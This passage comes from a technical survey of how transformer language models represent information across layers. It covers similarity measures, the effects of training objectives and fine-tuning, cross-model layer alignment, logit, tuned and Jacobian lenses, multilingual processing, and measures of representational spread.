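where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that it resembles CCA with each direction weighted by how much of the variation it explains in both layers.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares two layers by calculating the similarity of every pair of inputs within each layer, often as a cosine, and then correlating the two lists of similarities. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list what these and many other measures ignore, and note that what RSA ignores depends on the similarity function. The last row below assumes cosine similarity.

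| Measure | Rotating a layer | Rescaling a whole layer | Stretching some directions | Adding one fixed vector to every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| PWCCA | Changes the weights | Ignores | Changes the weights | Ignores |
| Linear CKA | Ignores | Ignores | Counts | Ignores |
| RSA | Ignores | Ignores | Counts | Counts |

A small invented example shows how far the measures can disagree. Four inputs have these vectors at two layers:

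| Input | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (10, −1) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−10, 1) |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (−10, −1) |

Layer B is layer A with the first entry multiplied by ten. CCA gives a perfect score of 1, and so does PWCCA, because every $\rho_i$ is 1 and the weights then make no difference. Linear CKA gives

$$\frac{40^2+4^2}{\sqrt{4^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{400^2+4^2}}\approx 0.71$$

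and RSA gives 0.51. At layer A, input 1 is as far from input 2 as from input 3. At layer B, inputs 1 and 2 are close neighbours and input 3 is far away. A linear probe could undo the stretch, so for a question about what a probe can read, CCA's answer is reasonable. For a question about which inputs the layer treats as alike, CKA and RSA are better guides.

Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten image-recognition networks of the same design from different random starting points and tested whether each layer was most similar to its counterpart in the other networks. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for PWCCA. The difference between measures was much smaller in transformers, where all of them passed the test.

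### One architecture, three training objectives

BERT and GPT-2 differ in their data and size as well as their objectives, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the objective. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) avoided this problem by training three versions of the same six-layer transformer, with vectors of 512 numbers. One learned to translate, one to predict the next token and one to restore masked tokens. All three started from the same initial weights and used the same English sentences, taken from 5.8 million English-German pairs. In the translation model, they studied only the encoder, which reads the English sentence and passes its top layer to a separate decoder. The patterns they found also held with other random starting points, with English-French data and with up to 38 million sentence pairs.

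They first estimated how much a token's vector reveals about which token it is. Mutual information is hard to estimate for continuous vectors, so they turned the vectors into discrete labels. For each layer, they collected the vectors of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters, and calculated the mutual information between the cluster and the token. With ten times as many clusters as tokens, the cluster label could in principle identify every token. A fall in the estimate means different tokens have begun to share clusters.

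In the left-to-right model, information about the current token fell steadily from the bottom layer to the top. It also fell in the translation encoder, but much less. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call these two phases context encoding and token reconstruction.

Attention could have brought this information back from other positions, but the estimate alone doesn't prove it. Clustering depends on the distances between vectors, so the token's identity could have remained in the vector but been outweighed for a few layers by information about context. The researchers found stronger evidence in a second experiment, which looked at positions where the masked model's input contained a random wrong token. Information about the wrong token fell with depth, while information about the right one rose. Since the right token was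 missing from that position in the input, the vector must have gained this information from its context. In the left-to-right model, information about the current token likewise fell while information about the next one rose.

A PWCCA comparison of the layers used more than 100,000 tokens for 512-dimensional vectors, which avoids the problem of too few inputs. Changing the training objective altered the representations far more than changing the random initialization did. The translation and masked models resembled each other more than either resembled the left-to-right model, perhaps because both process the whole sentence and must retain information about the token at each position.

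How much the vectors changed from one layer to the next also depended on the training objective. In the translation encoder, each layer changed the vectors less than the one below it. The changes did not shrink steadily in the other two models, which fits the idea that these models must discard part of the input before they can predict a token.

Frequent tokens changed more than rare ones at every layer of the translation encoder. In the left-to-right model, this difference shrank towards the top layers. In the masked model's upper layers, rare tokens changed more, presumably because a rare token is harder to reconstruct from a general description of its context.

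Voita and colleagues also measured each token's influence by preventing other tokens from attending to it at one layer and checking how much the other tokens' vectors changed. Rare tokens generally had the most influence, and their influence was extreme in the first layer of the translation model and throughout the left-to-right model. The masked model's lower layers relied on them less. The researchers suspected that masked training teaches a model not to rely on a single token before it has processed the context. To test this, they retrained the translation and left-to-right models with 10 percent of the input tokens replaced at random, and the extreme influence disappeared.

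Comparing which occurrences of a word lie closest together at each layer helps show what their vectors contain. If the nearest neighbours of an occurrence of "is" tend to follow the same word as it does, the vectors at that layer reflect the previous word. In the left-to-right model, the previous word mattered less in higher layers and the next word mattered more. In the masked model, the importance of both the previous and next words peaked at layer 2. The translation encoder preserved a token's position in the sentence much better than the other two models.

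Voita and colleagues repeated the test with supertags, detailed grammatical labels that specify which phrases a word combines with on its left and right. In the left-to-right model, information about the phrases on the left built up first, then was lost as information about the phrases on the right emerged. In the masked model, supertags became less important in the upper layers. Voita and colleagues connect this with Tenney and colleagues' finding that the contribution of BERT's layers to a linguistic task rises and then falls with depth. On this account, linguistic information becomes less prominent near the top because the model has to turn the vector back into a particular token, so the decline does not show when BERT has finished its linguistic analysis.

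These models were small by current standards, but the left-to-right model's loss of information about the current token fits Li and Subramani's finding that a word's dictionary form is harder to decode from deeper layers in newer left-to-right models.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning continues training with a new objective in place of the original one, usually briefly and on much less data. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base on dependency parsing, MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and SQuAD (finding the words in a passage that answer a question).

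One study used representational similarity analysis (RSA) on 5,000 tokens to compare each BERT layer before and after fine-tuning. Because RSA can pick up differences unrelated to a model's behaviour, the study averaged results over three BERT models pre-trained from scratch. On Wikipedia sentences, the bottom layers hardly changed for any task. The model fine-tuned on MNLI had a similarity of 0.84 to the original at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply, while the parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5.

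Two further experiments tested whether these changes matter for performance. In the first, the researchers froze the lower layers and fine-tuned only those above them. MNLI accuracy held up as long as the last two layers could change, while SQuAD performance dropped clearly when three or fewer could, and parsing suffered with fewer layers frozen. In the second, they removed the upper layers and fine-tuned what remained. Three layers came close to the full model on MNLI and five did on SQuAD, but parsing needed more. Most MNLI examples therefore seem to require little depth, whatever BERT's upper layers normally contribute.

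The result for parsing is surprising, because probes can already recover much of a sentence's grammar from the original BERT. Merchant and colleagues note that the probes' scores still leave plenty of room for improvement, and suggest that building a whole tree takes several layers. The structural probe did perform better on the parsing model, from layer 5 upwards.

Fine-tuning did not erase other linguistic information. On the eight edge-probing tasks, scores after fine-tuning were at most 2.9 points below the original BERT's, and fine-tuning on parsing raised the score for constituents by 4.4 points. Using only the input embedding lowered scores by 6 to 24 points. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) offer a geometric explanation in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*. They found that fine-tuning moves examples with different labels further apart but largely preserves their original arrangement.

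The models fine-tuned on MNLI and SQuAD differed from the original BERT much more on text from their own tasks than on Wikipedia sentences. Comparing models only on general text can therefore underestimate the effect of fine-tuning.

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose these models because their instruction tuning used only example responses, without the later preference training that most chat models receive. In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 of 64 layers, then fell to about 0.94 at the top. The changes are again concentrated near the output, at a relative depth of about 0.9.

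A CKA of 0.94 is still high, partly because CKA subtracts each version's average vector before comparing the versions, so a shift in that average doesn't affect it. Over the last five layers, the distance between the two average vectors rose from a negligible level to more than 12. However, vectors in the last layers are also longer, which makes a given distance there less significant. Zhao and colleagues also averaged the vectors of all tokens in a text before calculating CKA, so larger changes at individual tokens may have cancelled out.

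Zhao and colleagues found that the top layers were not the best place to train a model. They added small trainable matrices to one part of the network at a time, keeping the total number of trainable parameters roughly constant, and tested the models on grade-school mathematics. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training only the second fifth of the layers from the bottom gave 37.5 percent accuracy, compared with 28 percent for training all layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the top fifth gave 13.5 percent, compared with 19 percent for all layers. They also swapped blocks of layers between the original and tuned models and saw a slight advantage for the middle layers. On one general-knowledge test, however, the swaps changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, too little to show which layers mattered most.

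In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how change relates to importance. They fine-tuned four left-to-right models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They estimated how much each connection between attention heads, feed-forward steps and other components contributes to the answer. The 400 most important connections were enough to preserve at least 90 percent of performance, and corrupting them reduced performance much more than corrupting 400 random ones.

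The important components were concentrated in certain layers, but mostly not in those whose attention patterns or representations had changed most during fine-tuning. A component that was already useful may need little adjustment, while the layers near the output may change a great deal just to produce answers in a new format. Low similarity between a layer's representations before and after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that the layer is important for the new task.

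*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the layers most susceptible to change are partly predictable from the original model. They correspond to places where CKA between layers shifts abruptly.

### The same depth in different models

Models from different companies differ in training data, vocabulary and number of layers, but their layers follow a broadly similar sequence. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 2,048 texts from the web. For each text and layer, they took the vector of the last token and found the ten other texts with the closest vectors. They measured the similarity of two layers as the average share of these neighbours that the two layers had in common.

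For one text, an article about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but none of Llama's neighbours at layer 30 were among its neighbours at layer 10. Many of the neighbours at the lower layers ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so different models' neighbours can match for superficial reasons. Wolfram and Schein found no such shared feature at the higher layers.

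Layers at proportional depths tended to be the most similar, and this pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models. The match is only approximate. In the example, the first pair of layers has relative depths of 0.31 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and 0.48 in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. The second pair has relative depths of 0.94 and 0.95. Wolfram and Schein describe the shared sequence as stretched and squeezed to fit each architecture. They note that several earlier studies used other measures and did not find the pattern.

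The similarity between two models' layers at the same relative depth can vary with that depth. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 models, including BERT, GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, at matching relative depths using three measures. Its version of representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the rank order of distances between sentences. Procrustes rotates one model's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible. Linear predictivity allows any linear map, so it ignores stretching as well as rotation.

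With RSA, models resembled each other most in the early layers, and the similarity of their representations of varied sentences declined overall with depth. With the other two measures, similarity for the same sentences rose through the middle layers. The depth at which language models are most alike therefore depends on the measure. The measures may disagree because models come to hold similar information in the middle layers but weight its components differently, which a linear map can correct for and RSA can't. This can't be the whole explanation, because similarity also rose with Procrustes, which doesn't correct for different weights either.

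The similarity between models also depends on the sentences used. For groups of paraphrases, similarity measured with Procrustes and linear predictivity started high and declined with depth, the opposite of the trend for varied sentences. Sentences with the same grammatical form but different content gave the lowest similarity at every depth on all three measures.

Wu and Khosla also measured agreement about close neighbours separately from agreement about the overall layout. In their invented example, 20 points form five groups. If two models arrange the points identically within each group but place the groups differently, the local score is 1.00 and the overall RSA is 0.14. If they place the groups identically but the points within each group are shuffled, the local score is −0.16 and the overall RSA is 0.93.

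In the second-to-last layer of real models, on web text, overall RSA was about 0.53, but it was only about 0.10 when just the closest 0.5 percent of neighbours counted. The method probably exaggerates this gap, because it counts a pair of sentences as local if either model places them close together, which favours pairs on which the models disagree. The low local score doesn't contradict Wolfram and Schein, who measured whether models have the same neighbours, not whether the distances to those neighbours rank in the same order.

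The source of similarity between the models also changes with depth. Wu and Khosla gave one model intact sentences and the other the same sentences with the words in random order. In the first layer, this hardly reduced similarity on any of the three measures, so similarity there depends mostly on which words are present. The gap between intact and scrambled sentences widened through the middle layers. At the second-to-last layer, RSA was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 when one model received paraphrases and 0.22 when it received scrambled words.

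Some changes in meaning affected the similarity between models much more than others. When one model received "The president advised the doctor" and the other "The doctor advised the president", similarity barely fell at any depth. Changing "nobody" to "a person" had a much larger effect, which grew through the middle layers and shrank towards the output. Similarity between two models can therefore be high but barely reflect who did what to whom, even though probes can read these roles from the layers of a single model.

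## Reading a prediction from the middle layers

Similarity scores measure how much two layers differ, but not what the model would predict from either of them. Normally only the top layer's vectors pass through the output step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. Researchers can also apply that step to a middle layer, which often gives a readable guess at the next token. This method, called the logit lens, dates from 2020. Lu and colleagues used it for their readout scores.

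### The logit lens

To predict the next token, a left-to-right model normalises the top-layer vector at the current position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. The dot product of a row with the vector is that token's score, or logit, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens repeats these steps with the vector from layer $l$:

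$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\big)$$

This can work because of the residual stream. If $F_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds, the top-layer vector is

$$h_L=h_l+\sum_{k=l+1}^{L}F_k$$

The logit lens replaces the sum of the remaining layers' updates with zero, so it shows what the model would predict if those layers added nothing. In GPT-2, these predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one from layer to layer.

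The logit lens works less well on other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that on a sample text the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token.

The usual explanation is that middle layers use different coordinates from the last layer. Suppose layer 10 stores the evidence for "river" over "money" in the first entry of its vectors, and a later layer moves it to the second entry, where $W_U$ reads it. A linear probe could read the evidence at layer 10, but the logit lens would not.

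Belrose and colleagues describe two ways this mismatch arises. First, the additions from later layers may not average to zero, in which case the model relies on a constant shift that the lens leaves out. Second, the directions in which the vectors vary drift with depth. In Pythia 12B, two entries with very large variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the others.

The logit lens systematically favours some tokens over others. Researchers measured this bias by averaging the lens's probabilities over many texts and comparing them with the model's own average probabilities. They used KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ from those of Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits.

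### Two repairs

The tuned lens adds a learned matrix and a learned constant vector for each layer, which translate that layer's vectors into the coordinates of the last one:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l)=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_lh_l+b_l)$$

The model stays frozen, and training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Across the models that Belrose and colleagues tested, the tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports decoding accuracy in the middle layers of 5 to 8 percent with the logit lens and 30 to 36 percent with a learned lens. The paper also traced how a model completes "best" with its opposite, "worst". The relevant processing became visible six layers earlier with the tuned lens, so the depth at which a prediction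 seems to emerge depends partly on the lens.

Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to measure how many layers Pythia 12B needs before its top answer stops changing. On all 11 tasks they report, questions that needed more layers tended to be ones the model learned later in training. With the logit lens, this correlation was negative on two of the tasks.

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, took a simpler approach. For any two layers $l<l'$, they used linear regression to find the matrix that best turns the lower layer's vectors into the higher layer's:

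$$\min_A\sum_s\big\lVert A\,h_s^{(l)}-h_s^{(l')}\big\rVert^2$$

Here $s$ runs over 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, with one random position from each. The map is trained to match the later vector, whereas the tuned lens is trained to match the final probabilities. Mapping a vector straight to the top layer and applying the output step gives a prediction without running the layers in between.

In the early layers of the 48-layer GPT-2, the top token from the mapped vectors matched the model's own top token 28 to 45 percent of the time. Up to layer 44, the match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher with mapping than when reading the vectors directly, as the logit lens does.

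The difference was even clearer in BERT-large, where the researchers masked the chosen position and tried to read BERT's prediction for it. Direct reading almost never worked in the first ten layers, but from layer 3 onwards the linear map recovered more than a quarter of the final predictions. BERT rescales the residual stream after every addition, which may be why its layers share coordinates less well than GPT-2's. Direct reading improved in the upper half, closer to the layers where masked models rebuild the identity of each token.

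Yom Din and colleagues found that maps fitted to news articles worked almost as well on Wikipedia, and vice versa, so the maps are not specific to one kind of text.

### One sentence through BERT

Yom Din and colleagues list the five most likely tokens at each of three depths of BERT-large for the sentence "Aldridge had shoulder surgery in ___", where the blank stands for the mask symbol. "Direct" means applying only the output step, and "mapped" means applying the linear map and then the output step.

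| Rank | Layer 4, direct | Layer 4, mapped | Layer 12, direct | Layer 12, mapped | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fellowship | time | cyclist | 2009 | september |
| 2 | employment | it | emergencies | 2008 | november |
| 3 | agreement | her | seniors | 2010 | december |
| 4 | -ostal | them | cycling | 2006 | august |
| 5 | -com | work | pennsylvania | 2007 | july |

The mapped tokens at layer 4 are mostly words that can follow "in", but they have little to do with surgery. By layer 12 all five are years, so the vector indicates that the answer is a date. The remaining layers replace the years with months. Both fit the sentence, and the table doesn't show why BERT predicts months instead of years.

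Direct reading doesn't show this progression. Some of its tokens don't depend on the sentence. For a second prompt, about being asked to "continue reading", the top five tokens again include "fellowship" and "-com" at layer 4 and "seniors" at layer 12. Belrose and colleagues measured this kind of bias in GPT-Neo.

Across 50 sentences and all layers, the researchers judged 85.4 percent of the mapped tokens grammatically possible, compared with 52.8 percent of the direct ones.

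### What a trained lens may add

A trained lens can find predictions that the logit lens misses, but it may also produce part of the prediction itself. Its only input is the layer's vector, so it can't add information about the text, but it can perform some of the computation that later layers would otherwise do, or favor tokens that the model tends to predict in general.

Belrose and colleagues partly addressed this by training the lens to match the model's own output, so the training doesn't reward right answers when the model's output is wrong. But this safeguard has limits. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested tuned lenses on sequences from a random process with known probabilities. The lenses' predictions from intermediate layers were closer to the true probabilities than the models' final output was. The later layers may make a good estimate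 worse, or the lens may smooth out the model's errors.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tests whether the lens and the model depend on the same directions in the vectors. It finds the directions whose removal changes the lens's predictions most, then removes each one from the model's own vectors and runs the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between the effect on the lens and the effect on the model was 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. This is good evidence that the lens uses information the model also uses, at least in that layer. The lens could still reach an answer earlier than the model does.

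*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, reports that in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix $A_l$ left the vectors practically unchanged. Its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant $b_l$, which is the same for every input. The improvement at these depths therefore reflects what the model usually predicts, not what the layer contains about the text.

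The study proposes a different correction, the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to a layer's vector affects the top-layer vectors at the same position and all later ones, then averages this effect over positions and 1,000 texts:

$$J_l=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]_{t'\ge t},\qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_l)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_lh_l)\big)$$

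The tuned lens matched the model's next-token predictions best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens matched them worst through most of the network. But the Jacobian lens was best, and the tuned lens worst, at recovering concepts that the model needs to reach an answer but doesn't output. A lens trained to match the output, as the tuned lens is, tends to skip such intermediate steps. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The Jacobian lens showed "nine" and then, at higher layers, "seven", before switching to the next token of the copied sentence.

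The Jacobian lens's output is mostly noise in early layers. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* reports that the lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain the early failures mathematically. The lens averages the effects of small changes to a layer's vectors. This average describes the remaining layers well only if those layers act almost linearly or the vectors follow a bell curve, and the errors grow with the number of layers left. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* proposes a modified version that produces fewer incoherent tokens.

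### How feed-forward steps promote words

A lens shows that a prediction has changed between two layers, but not which part of the model changed it. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) studied the contribution of the feed-forward step in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. Leaving out the constant term, they wrote its output as a sum over its hidden units:

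$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i m_iv_i$$

Here $m_i$ is how active unit $i$ is for this token, and $v_i$ is the unit's row in the second weight matrix, which stays the same for every text. Before normalisation, adding $m_iv_i$ to the residual stream changes the logit of token $w$ by

$$m_i\,(u_w\cdot v_i)$$

where $u_w$ is the row of $W_U$ for that token. Multiplying $v_i$ by $W_U$ therefore shows which tokens the unit promotes when it is active.

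For many units, the most promoted tokens formed a recognisable group. One unit in GPT-2 promoted words for food and drink, such as "coffee" and "tea", and another promoted units of measurement. The feed-forward step adds many such vectors at once, so a word can become the top prediction because several active units promote it. Geva and colleagues found that tokens become the top prediction mainly because units promote them, rather than because the model eliminates other candidates.

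They also increased the activity of a few units in GPT-2 that promote inoffensive language. This reduced the toxicity of its text by almost half, which shows that these vectors can affect what the model writes. The groups are less certain, particularly in lower layers, because the method assumes, as the logit lens does, that every layer uses the coordinates of $W_U$. Units of this kind are called prediction neurons in a later hypothesis that divides a model's layers into four stages.

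### English words in the middle layers

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2, a model trained mostly on English. One prompt listed French words with their Chinese translations and ended with "fleur", the French for "flower". The expected answer was a Chinese character, and the prompt contained no English. But in the middle layers, the English word "flower" was more likely than the Chinese character, which became the more likely of the two only towards the top layers.

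The same pattern appeared with other languages and tasks. In the lower layers, the lens showed no meaningful answer in any language. In the middle layers, it showed the right meaning, usually in English, and in the last layers, it showed the right word in the right language.

Llama 2 may translate the input into English, work out the answer and translate it back. Wendler and colleagues prefer another interpretation, in which the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no single language but lie closer to English words than to others because of the training data. The logit lens can't distinguish these possibilities, because it turns every vector into a ranking of tokens. If a vector represented the idea of a flower in no particular language, the lens would still output the word whose row in $W_U$ fits best. A tuned lens would be even less suitable, because it is trained to match the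 final output and so would tend to show the Chinese word instead of the English one.

Experiments that change the vectors are more informative. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) averaged the vectors for one concept from translation prompts in several languages and inserted the result into another translation prompt. The models translated the concept at least as well as before. This supports the view that the models use concepts shared across languages, since an average over languages would be an odd substitute for a specific English word.

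English still seems to have a special role. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found English words in the middle layers of several models processing French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, mainly where the next word carried much of the meaning. Steering vectors computed from English text also changed the models' output more effectively than vectors computed from text in the output language. Both results could arise without the model composing an English sentence internally, if its concepts are shared across languages but English has shaped them more than other languages have.

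### Early guesses and later corrections

The doubts about trained lenses matter most in the lowest layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens to follow next-token predictions in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At Pythia's first layer, more than 75 percent of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third at the last layer. Later layers replaced roughly 80 percent of the early predictions of these frequent tokens, and almost every early prediction of a rarer token.

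Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". In their account, the early layers have gathered little context, so the model first predicts the statistically safest tokens, then corrects them as later layers gather more context.

With the logit lens, however, the early predictions are mostly rare tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known failures in early layers, and they ran two tests to check whether the tuned lens had created the effect. In the first, the average probability the tuned lens gave each token at early layers closely matched the model's final average. In the second, they trained a new lens in which errors on the word "the" counted a thousandth as much, and "the" was still the second most common early prediction.

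The first test doesn't exclude an artefact. Suppose that a lens could extract nothing at all from a layer and had to give the same probabilities $q$ for every text. Its training would then lead it to the model's average output:

$$\arg\min_q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big]=\mathbb{E}[p]$$

where $p$ is the model's final distribution for a text. Such a lens would pass the first test perfectly, and its top prediction would always be a very frequent token. The second test is stronger, but it changed the weight of only one word. If a constant shift promotes "a", "of" and other common words, it may promote "the" along with them. The findings on Sonnet 4.5 make this explanation plausible, though nobody has shown that it holds for the four models here. The early "guess" may therefore mean only that the lens found little to read.

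Word frequency may also partly explain another result. In Pythia and Llama 3, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. If the lens mostly predicts common words in the early layers whatever the input, it will often match the model's final prediction early when that prediction is a common word. This could also inflate the share of GPT-2's predictions that Yom Din and colleagues recovered from its early layers.

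The results for longer answers are harder to explain by frequency. When Pythia correctly completed a fact with a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is much easier to predict.

For multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens suggested that the model first moves all the valid options to the top of its ranking and only later chooses between them. Gupta and colleagues checked this with a test that doesn't depend on any lens. They took the vector at the answer position from a sentiment task, whose options were "positive" and "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a question with options A to D. Pythia still answered with one of the four letters after a swap in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after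 a swap in the later layers. The lens predicted the layer of this switch well in three of the four models but not in Llama 3, where "neutral" was among the top candidates even though it wasn't an option.

### From context to prediction

In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) looked for a similar switch by changing the representation of either the input or the answer. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B with phrases of the form "Four months from May is", using every combination of starting month and interval.

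Researchers changed the input month, for example from "May" to "June", by subtracting the average vector for "May" at a given layer from the average for "June" and adding the difference to the vector of the word "May". To change the answer, they made the same kind of edit at the last token of the prompt, using the average vectors for prompts that led the model to predict each month. Changing the input worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the answer worked in roughly the last third.

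Part of this division is inevitable, because the last position has no answer to change until attention copies the starting month there, and after that, changing the original word can no longer affect the answer. The layer where the switch occurs shows when this transfer happens in a calendar task, but it may happen at a different layer in other tasks.

Haim and McNamee repeated the intervention at the last token, changing the vector's direction but keeping its length. This still changed the answer in the late layers. Changing only the length had no effect at any layer. On ordinary Wikipedia text, the angle between two tokens' vectors reflected how different the model's predictions for them were only in the late layers. The straight-line distance between the vectors, which also depends on their lengths, showed no stable relationship with the predictions.

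The output step explains much of this. Multiplying a vector by a positive number multiplies all its logits by the same number, which makes the probabilities more or less extreme but doesn't change the ranking of tokens. These models also normalise the vector before the output step, which removes the effect on the probabilities. The direction of a top-layer vector must therefore determine the prediction. In the experiment, this was already true, to a good approximation, over roughly the last third of the layers.

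## Compression and expansion of the representation space

A layer's vectors may not spread through all of the space available to them. They could all point in nearly the same direction, or vary along only a few dimensions. Researchers measure this spread to find where a model compresses its representations and where it expands them. The results for the middle layers of left-to-right models seem contradictory, because one common measure shows the spread collapsing and another shows it peaking.

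### Measuring spread

Anisotropy is the average cosine between the vectors of two randomly chosen words. It is near 0 if the vectors point equally in all directions and near 1 if they are crowded into a narrow cone.

Matrix-based entropy measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over its principal directions. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix $Z$, each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^{\top}$ is the vectors' total squared length along one principal direction. Dividing by the sum of the eigenvalues gives that direction's share, $p_i$:

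$$S(Z)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

The exponential $e^{S}$ can be read as the effective number of directions. Here are two invented sets of vectors with four principal directions each.

| Shares of the four directions | Entropy | Effective directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.2 |

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface on which the vectors lie, even if that surface is curved. An estimator called TwoNN calculates it from the distances between neighbours. For each vector $i$, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest one, which gives a ratio $\mu_i$. If the vectors are about equally dense throughout each small neighbourhood, the ratios follow a distribution that depends only on the dimension $d$, and the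 best estimate from $N$ vectors is

$$p(\mu)=\frac{d}{\mu^{d+1}},\qquad \hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_i\ln\mu_i}$$

In a high-dimensional space, a slightly larger radius encloses many more points, so the second-nearest neighbour is hardly farther away than the nearest. An average $\ln\mu$ of 0.5 implies 2 dimensions, and an average of 0.05 implies 20.

Entropy and intrinsic dimension can differ widely for the same vectors. Points spread evenly around a circle centred on the origin have two effective directions, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single angle locates each one. Adding the same very long vector to every point leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the intrinsic dimension stays at 1. But almost all the squared length then lies along one direction, so the entropy falls towards 0.

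### The narrow cone

In the top layer of GPT-2, the vectors for almost any two words point in nearly the same direction. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that the average cosine similarity between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of the 12-layer model, then rose steeply to almost 1 at layer 12. BERT and ELMo also generally became more anisotropic with depth, although BERT's second-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last.

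Ethayarajh also measured how much a word's vector depends on its sentence. The measure, self-similarity, is the average cosine between a word's vectors in different sentences, minus the layer's anisotropy. The subtraction is needed because a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of "dog" is not high if random words average 0.99. Self-similarity fell with depth in all three models and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer, so the vectors seemed to become more specific to their context. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarity. They have few senses but occur in many contexts, which suggests that the models do more than choose among a few senses for each word. On average, a single fixed vector could explain less than 5 percent of the variation in a word's vectors.

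A few entries in the vectors cause much of the anisotropy. A cosine is a sum with one term per entry:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_iv_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

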